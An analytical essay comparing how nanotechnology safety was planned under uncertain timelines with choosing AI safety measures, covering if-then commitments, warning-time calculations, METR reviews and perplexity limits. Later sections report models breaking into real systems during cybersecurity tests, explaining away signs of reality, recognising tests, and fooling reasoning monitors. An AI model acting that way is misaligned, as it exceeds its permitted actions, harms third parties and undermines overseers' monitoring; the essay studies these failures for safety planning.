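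Drexler also complained that swarms of "nanobugs" had come to dominate popular ideas of advanced nanotechnology. But in a British survey from about the same time, commissioned by the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, only 29 percent of people had heard of nanotechnology and 19 percent could offer any definition. Of those who could define it, 68 percent thought it would improve life and 4 percent, or less than 1 percent of everyone surveyed, thought it would make life worse.

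Grey goo probably did more damage among the people who ran and funded research. Phoenix said that leaders of the National Nanotechnology Initiative and the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, decided to oppose APM in the 1990s and after because they worried that its perceived risks would lead policymakers to cut funding for nanotechnology in general. Phoenix was an APM advocate, but Drexler also thought that efforts to escape the association with grey goo had led scientists to deny that the original idea could work.

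### Particles that were already on sale

The British survey was part of a study that the UK government requested in 2003. The two academies found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and that conclusion has held up so far. Nearly all of their 21 recommendations concerned nanotechnology that already existed.

Their main worry was free nanoparticles, which people might breathe in or absorb through the skin. Particles fixed inside a material, such as a tennis racket's frame, seemed much less likely to get out. Small particles can be more toxic than the same weight of larger ones because chemical reactions happen at the surface. For spheres,

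surface area per gram = 6 ÷ (density × diameter)

so a gram of particles 20 nanometres across has 50 times the surface of a gram of particles 1,000 nanometres across. A safety test on the larger particles could therefore give the wrong answer for the smaller ones. Nanoparticles also seemed likely to enter cells more easily.

Few researchers had studied what happens when people inhale manufactured nanoparticles, so the academies relied mostly on studies of polluted air and mineral dust. They also warned that carbon nanotubes, which are long and thin, might harm people as asbestos does. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues tested this by injecting nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring like those caused by asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. The injections bypassed the lungs, so the experiment showed that the fibres could be dangerous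 but not how often workers would inhale harmful amounts. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic and found too little evidence to classify the others.

Regulators eventually adopted versions of several recommendations:

| Recommendation in 2004 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Consider lower workplace limits for nanoparticles | In 2011 a US government institute recommended a limit for titanium dioxide nanoparticles eight times stricter than for larger particles |
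| Name nanoparticles in lists of ingredients | Since 2013 the EU has required the word "nano" in the ingredients lists of cosmetics |
| Assess the safety of nanoparticle ingredients before allowing them in products | Since 2013 cosmetics companies have generally had to notify the European Commission six months before selling them |
| Treat nanoparticles as new chemicals | Since 2020 EU chemicals law has explicitly required safety data on them, although it doesn't treat them as new chemicals |
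| Spend £5–6 million a year for ten years on a research centre | The UK government did not provide this dedicated funding |

The British report doesn't deserve all the credit for the rules, since American and European regulators had their own reasons to act. Some are also weaker than the academies wanted, and the chemicals rule took more than 15 years. Still, the academies had identified a plausible hazard before there was much direct evidence, and researchers could then test it. They also recommended reviews after two and five years, so that the government could adjust its policy as evidence came in. They saw no case for the moratorium on nanomaterials that some campaigners wanted.

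### Did speculation crowd out real problems?

Philosophers disagreed about whether people should think about distant machines at all. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann criticised writers on the ethics of nanotechnology who began by saying that if some technology becomes possible, it will have certain consequences, and then demanded that we deal with those consequences now, as though the technology were already on its way. Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on incredible futures while current developments needed attention.

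Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that ruling out speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and would exclude some of the most important work in ethics. She argued that ethicists should concentrate on whatever would protect or produce the most value, whether or not the problem is current or likely. Ronald Sandler, a philosopher at Northeastern University, took a similar position on timing in *Nanotechnology* (2009), which lists "Too Soon to Tell" as one of three misconceptions about nanotechnology's social and ethical issues.

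Roache seems right that a small chance of a very large harm can deserve attention. But this reasoning requires keeping track of how small the chance is, and Nordmann complained that writers stop doing so. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, for example, called nanofactories "almost certain" by 2020, so its argument for preparing hardly treated them as hypothetical.

There is less evidence that work on APM displaced work on present hazards. The two British academies dealt with grey goo briefly, then discussed sunscreen and factory air. People told Open Philanthropy that little of the academic work on nanotechnology's ethics had anything to do with APM. According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Ben Snodin estimated that by 2022 about one full-time person was working on nanotechnology strategy, which is too few to have displaced much. But Nordmann was also writing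 about human enhancement and brain implants, where speculation may have taken up more of ethicists' time.

The greater harm may have been to the advocates' own credibility. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) found that APM's early advocates wrote for the public and attracted a lot of media coverage before they had done much technical work. This irritated chemists, who saw unsupported ideas getting more attention than their research. Open Philanthropy also heard that academics who study responsible innovation treat the Drexler–Smalley dispute as a warning against focusing on the distant future.

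Whether alienating scientists did harm depends partly on whether faster progress towards APM would have been good, which Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours were both unsure about. If APM would mostly have brought new weapons, a delay may even have helped. But the hostility also discouraged the experts best placed to judge whether the danger was real, which was a loss either way.

Andrew Maynard co-chaired a US government working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects. In a 2023 article in The Conversation, he and Sean Dudley argued that nanotechnology succeeded because its developers consulted widely and early. Activists, educators and social scientists helped to shape standards and research plans, even though many knew little about the technical details. Maynard and Dudley thought it was a mistake to rely on company executives and technical experts for AI policy.

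Consultation was probably worthwhile, but it's hard to tell how much it achieved. Maynard helped run the effort he praises, and no comparable country developed nanomaterials without it. Consumers may have accepted nanomaterials mainly because they seldom noticed them. Consultation also didn't win over environmental extremists, who carried out a bombing campaign against nanotechnology researchers. The lesson comes almost entirely from nanomaterials, so it gives little guidance on what to do about a machine that may be decades away.

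### Waiting for a warning

Open Philanthropy considered that problem in 2015. Drexler told it that he knew of no technical research agenda for making APM safe, although researchers had already proposed such agendas for AI. Policy research seemed premature, because few experts agreed that APM was feasible and governments were unlikely to act on research about a technology they didn't believe in. One option was to monitor the field instead. Adam Marblestone suggested checking periodically how far the science had come and how serious the risks looked, so that funders could do more if APM came closer.

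This plan relies on advance warning. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a sudden increase in dangerous abilities was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless a government developed APM in secret. Snodin also expected clear warning signs. 80,000 Hours gives the example of companies forming to do the research, and says people might be able to reduce the risks later without working on them now.

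Phoenix was less confident about the exception. He pointed out that a government could hire less famous physicists and chemists, so people who expected to notice a secret project when leading scientists stopped publishing might miss it. He had reversed his earlier position and come to prefer that hobbyists and academics develop APM in the open, because development would be more gradual and other countries could see it happening. CBN's programme suggests that outsiders may learn about a project's funding long before they learn about its results.

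A simple calculation shows how much depends on the warning. Early work makes a difference only if APM arrives and the warning comes too late to do the same work afterwards. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that APM arrives by 2040, and a 10 percent chance that the warning would be too short. The chance that the early work is needed is

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

or one in 500. Now suppose the work takes much longer, as an arms treaty might, so that the chance of too little warning is 60 percent. The result rises to 0.012, or about one in 80. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why someone might start on a slow task early and leave a quick one until later. They also leave out the size of the harm. One chance in 500 of needing the work could still justify a few salaries if the alternative was a devastating war.

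Early work can also do harm. 80,000 Hours warns that drawing attention to APM might speed up its development, and that poor early research could put better researchers off the subject. Even so, it thought in 2022 that at least two or three people should work on the problem full time, which seems about right for a risk that is unlikely, serious and poorly understood.

### Judging preparation by what people knew

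Preparing for APM may have been reasonable even though it hasn't arrived. Fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns, depending on the chance of a fire, the value of the house and the price of the policy. Someone who gave APM a 2 percent chance of arriving by 2026 should have been 98 percent confident that it wouldn't, so its absence is hardly any evidence against that estimate. It is strong evidence against the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's estimate, and a plan that made sense only if nanofactories were almost certain by 2020 was a bad plan.

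Some of the work was still more useful than the rest. Rules on nanoparticles dealt with products that people were already making and using, so their value never depended on a forecast about APM. Among the measures aimed at the end state, Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 paper has probably held up best. If they are right that factories don't need wild replicators, that conclusion won't go out of date, and reaching it took few resources.

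The detailed rules for replicators did worse, because the Guidelines of 2000 concentrated on a kind of machine that designers were already abandoning. Drexler wrote in 2004 that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. A single rule against building replicators that can survive in the wild would have kept most of the benefit. Jacobstein's 2006 version moved in that direction by emphasizing factories that contain no autonomous replicators.

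Drexler and Phoenix thought the most serious danger was that a country could use nanofactories to make new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. Safety work made the least progress on this danger, but the lack of an answer has not yet done any harm because nobody has built a nanofactory.

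## Choosing AI safety measures when timing is uncertain

Nanotechnology safety planners wrote rules for replicators that nobody could build. AI safety planners can test their ideas on working models, but they don't know how long they have before AI could replace top experts. As of late 2026, forecasts range from 2027 to about 2040. Companies and governments can't build every safeguard at once, so they have to decide which ones to start on.

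Some people would begin with harms that have already happened, because a real failure leaves evidence about its cause and engineers can check whether a fix works. METR's president took a similar line before a US Senate subcommittee, stressing that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, would rather make society resilient to many kinds of trouble than rely on one forecast.

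Others would tie safeguards to what a model can do, requiring expensive protections only when a model can help someone build a weapon. People who expect such a model next year and people who expect it in 2050 can support the same policy.

A third camp wants to prepare now for an end state whose date is unknown, because some safeguards may take longer to build than any warning will allow. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes this case most bluntly. It describes commitments a careful person would have made in 2020, such as halting development if AI behaved deceptively or feigned good intentions. It argues that models have now met or nearly met every condition on that list, so companies should pause.

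### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained threshold policies in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The *tripwire*, the ability that triggers the promise, is the ability to give a malicious novice advice good enough for a substantial chance of producing a catastrophic weapon. He pictured someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. If a model can give such advice, the developer must make sure that determined users can't get it and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run a copy.

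Nobody can safely run that experiment, so developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is presumably far from the tripwire, but one that does well might be close to it or still a long way off. Karnofsky therefore suggested leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests show the tripwire is near.

The ability to advise on weapons was one of six candidate tripwires Karnofsky (2024) proposed in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he also argued that companies should publish imperfect policies early and improve them, as they do with products. He now works at Anthropic on its threshold policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, so he has an interest in the approach.

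The three companies that had published detailed frameworks by 2024 differed in the "then" part of their if-then commitments. OpenAI graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower. Anthropic defined "AI safety levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Google DeepMind listed "critical capability levels" but chose safeguards case by case.

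All three have since rewritten their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI kept only the high and critical levels, requiring safeguards before release for high-risk systems and during development for critical ones. It also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protection. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally whenever safeguards weren't ready, and began to rely more on regular public risk reports.

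Karnofsky had foreseen part of this. He thought that voluntary promises were useful for experiments but wouldn't stop companies from racing toward large profits, and that regulation would eventually have to replace the promises.

### When waiting is safe

Waiting for a milestone is safe only if the time between noticing it and reaching the danger is at least as long as the safeguard takes to build. If ability grows by steady doublings, the condition is

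*n* × *d* − *L* ≥ *B*

where *n* is the number of doublings between the trigger and the danger, *d* is the time each doubling takes, *L* is the delay before anyone notices that a model has passed the trigger, and *B* is the building time.

Suppose a company plans to start building a safeguard when AI is three doublings away from a dangerous level, and the safeguard takes 18 months to build. At four months per doubling, the company has only 12 months, six fewer than it needs. Starting at the same point would have given it 21 months at the older rate of seven months per doubling.

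| Doubling time | Delay in noticing | Warning left | Against an 18-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | None | 21 months | 3 months to spare |
| 7 months | 3 months | 18 months | Just in time |
| 4 months | None | 12 months | 6 months late |
| 4 months | 3 months | 9 months | 9 months late |

So a trigger can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the pace changed around April 2024. A company that had set its thresholds based on the earlier pace would have had roughly half the warning time it planned for.

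The company could set the trigger earlier. If ability doubles every four months and there is a three-month delay, a safeguard that takes 18 months needs a trigger 5.25 doublings before the danger, when ability is about 1/38 of the dangerous level. If the danger began with agents that can complete a month of expert work, or 167 hours, the trigger would be a time horizon of 4.4 hours. METR's measurements passed that in November 2025. Nobody knows whether a month is the dangerous length, and a week or a year would give a very different trigger. With an early trigger, the company may also spend 18 months protecting people from something that turns out to be harmless.

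Tests can miss the milestone. Suppose a company tests every three months, each round has a 70 percent chance of detecting that a model has passed the trigger, and the safeguard takes six months. With 12 months of warning, tests at zero, three and six months would all be early enough to put the safeguard in place. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. But if they fail for the same reason, it could be nearly 30 percent. This could happen if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may be aware of tests more often than it believes.

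If a safeguard isn't ready in time, a company can pause until it is. In the example, the pause would last six months, or nine if the company noticed late. Karnofsky's version included a promise to delay for this reason, so it matters that companies have weakened that promise. If a rival kept going for those six months, doubling its ability every four months, its ability would grow to 2.8 times its starting level, and it might not have the safeguard either.

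### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's estimate of the danger from misaligned models, which pursue something their developers didn't intend, has risen slightly. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that such models would contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

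METR checked the new rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Safeguards and alignment training contributed less. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

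A model's weakness is an uncomfortable reason to give it a low risk rating. A toddler who can't reach the door handle doesn't need a lock, but the parents should fit one before the child grows. The argument that the model is safe gets weaker as its ability grows, while the company's published rating may stay the same until the next report.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

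A second review, published on 5 November, is more relevant to the problem of noticing late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI will automate AI research, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The review came nearly four months after that date, a delay that would use up almost a third of the warning in the worked example.

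METR didn't say that the models had definitely crossed the threshold, and an early warning threshold is supposed to come well before the danger. But a threshold can give a clear signal only if people can tell which side of it a model is on. Anthropic had also updated this threshold since its previous risk report. Correcting a badly chosen threshold can be reasonable, but each correction makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model stays below it because the model is safer or because the threshold is more lenient.

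METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk. More access helps, but it doesn't make a vague threshold precise. METR got much more access for the later autumn assessment, including extensive private data, but it reported that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

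### What the 2026 incidents revealed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. An outside partner built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures.

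By September, Anthropic had revised its view. Its fuller assessment found two problems in the models themselves: they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they pursued the task recklessly. The company had seen milder forms of both in earlier models. The assessment found no new kind of misalignment, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence.

This is good support for starting with observed failures. The earlier, milder cases correctly indicated what kinds of problems would follow, and the incidents then gave researchers a way to test fixes. In a simulated version of the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The improvement may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that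 they were in a simulation.

Anthropic also couldn't tell from the milder failures how bad the next case would be, and its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It now tests for this, though another untested combination could lead to the next failure.

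Anthropic took about seven months to detect a break-in at a real company. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. In August, it found a fourth incident in that set, the January break-in. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Some of Anthropic's new monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour in tests. An engineer who planned safeguards purely from theory might easily have relied on the monitors that read reasoning.

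Anthropic also described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It says the incidents are one reason it supports a coordinated, verifiable slowdown of the whole industry.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

A coordinated slowdown requires a way to measure the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September, but as Cornelißen noted in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), this left open what the labs should measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

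During *pretraining*, the first and longest-established stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word fragment in an enormous amount of text. To score it, researchers show it text it has never seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each fragment that actually came next. Then

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. OpenAI measures perplexity on its private computer code. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the perplexities calculated from the losses.

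| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Labs would agree on limits and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This is an if-then commitment with a numerical condition. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that their essay names no outside body to check compliance.

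The measure is appealing because researchers can calculate it before the later stages of training and use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for limits.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's losses and explaining why loss is a poor limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not reflect the effects of *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If labs capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

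OpenAI's chart supports Kaplan on this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over those years AI agents went from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of several hours, and a limit on perplexity would have detected hardly any of that progress.

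Kaplan also points out that each lab tests on its own private code, so the labs' numbers aren't comparable. The way a model divides text into fragments also affects the loss, which could make a limit easy to game. Suppose a lab switches to slightly longer fragments, so that the same text contains 10 percent fewer of them. If the model predicts the text as a whole as well as before, its loss per fragment rises from 0.76 to 0.76 ÷ 0.9, or 0.84. The model that produced the mathematics would then appear to be well short of that level again.

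Standard test text and an agreed correction could fix the problem with the fragments, but they wouldn't show where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is an educated guess, like a date for a nanofactory, although people will be able to check it much sooner.

Another proposal would limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their research to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than count some capability research as harmless. Limiting computing power would cover reinforcement learning, which perplexity leaves out, but someone would have to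 inspect what the computers are doing. The limit would also miss algorithms that achieve more with the same computing power. A limit that applied when any one of several measures reached its threshold would be harder to evade, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### Which measures depend on the date

These proposals need very different amounts of time, and some would lose little by waiting.

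| Measure | When to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cut test systems off from the internet | Now | Models have already broken out of faulty tests |
| Report incidents and admit outside evaluators | Now | Every later decision needs the information |
| Protect weights from foreign intelligence services | Early | One weak link can undo the rest |
| Develop tests that predict behaviour in real use | Early | Nobody yet knows how |
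| Agree on how to verify a joint slowdown | Early | Rivals have to negotiate it |
| Fix an exact perplexity limit | Later | Nobody knows which value is dangerous |
| Write detailed rules for one design of AI | Later | The design may change |

The measures to start now are useful on any timeline because they address systems that people already use. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been properly isolated. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argues for cheap, practical safeguards that other companies might copy. These safeguards take engineering time and slow some research, and a company that reports its failures risks bad publicity that a secretive rival avoids.

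The best objection to safety measures such as monitoring, computer security and honest reporting is that they may stop working when they matter most. A monitor that detects misbehavior in today's models might miss it in a model that can predict what the monitor will flag, and a good record with weak models could make people overconfident. Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent break-ins, so extra public money might achieve more elsewhere. I still expect most of these measures to be worth their cost, because even a plan for much stronger AI needs secure computers and honest reports.

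The case for starting early depends on the warning-time condition. In the illustrative APM calculation, which assumed a 60 percent chance of too little warning, the chance that early work would be needed was about one in 80. Ege Erdil gives a 20 percent chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029. With the same 60 percent, the chance that early work will be needed is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, or about one in eight. Erdil's dates are among the later ones, so someone who finds the 2027 forecasts far-fetched could still want to begin the safety work that takes a long time.

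Some of that work is already behind schedule. In 2024 Karnofsky outlined a path in which companies would experiment for a year or two, auditors and industry standards would follow, and regulators might have proven practices to write into law after about two years. The White House accord that the labs signed in September 2026 is still voluntary, and the time horizon doubled several times during those two years.

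Early work takes up scarce researchers and political attention, and it can target the wrong machine, as the Foresight Guidelines did with their rules for replicators. Safety researchers who prepare for one kind of superintelligence could likewise waste years. This objection applies less to secure weights and verified agreements, which would be useful for many kinds of AI, than to research that assumes a particular design.

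Delay makes sense when waiting brings information and acting early is expensive or hard to undo. Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. An exact limit chosen too soon might block useful medicine and science while missing the dangerous ability, and labs that had planned around the limit would then have a reason to defend it. But waiting leaves people without protection in the meantime.

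*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes the best objection to waiting for better information, which is that people who keep waiting can explain away each warning as it arrives. Discounting some warnings can be reasonable. A promise written in 2020 to stop at the first sign of deception might have been a poor one, since a weak model can deceive someone in a test without being able to cause a catastrophe. But that reasoning holds only while models are weak, and METR doubts that current methods would show when they no longer are. A company that wants to delay a safeguard should at least write down what would change its mind and let an outsider judge whether it has happened.

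A pause falls into both groups. A six-month pause may be more useful late, when researchers can study the models that worry them, than early, when the models are still harmless. But rivals can't pause together until they agree on what counts as pausing and how to check it, and those negotiations could easily take longer than the pause.
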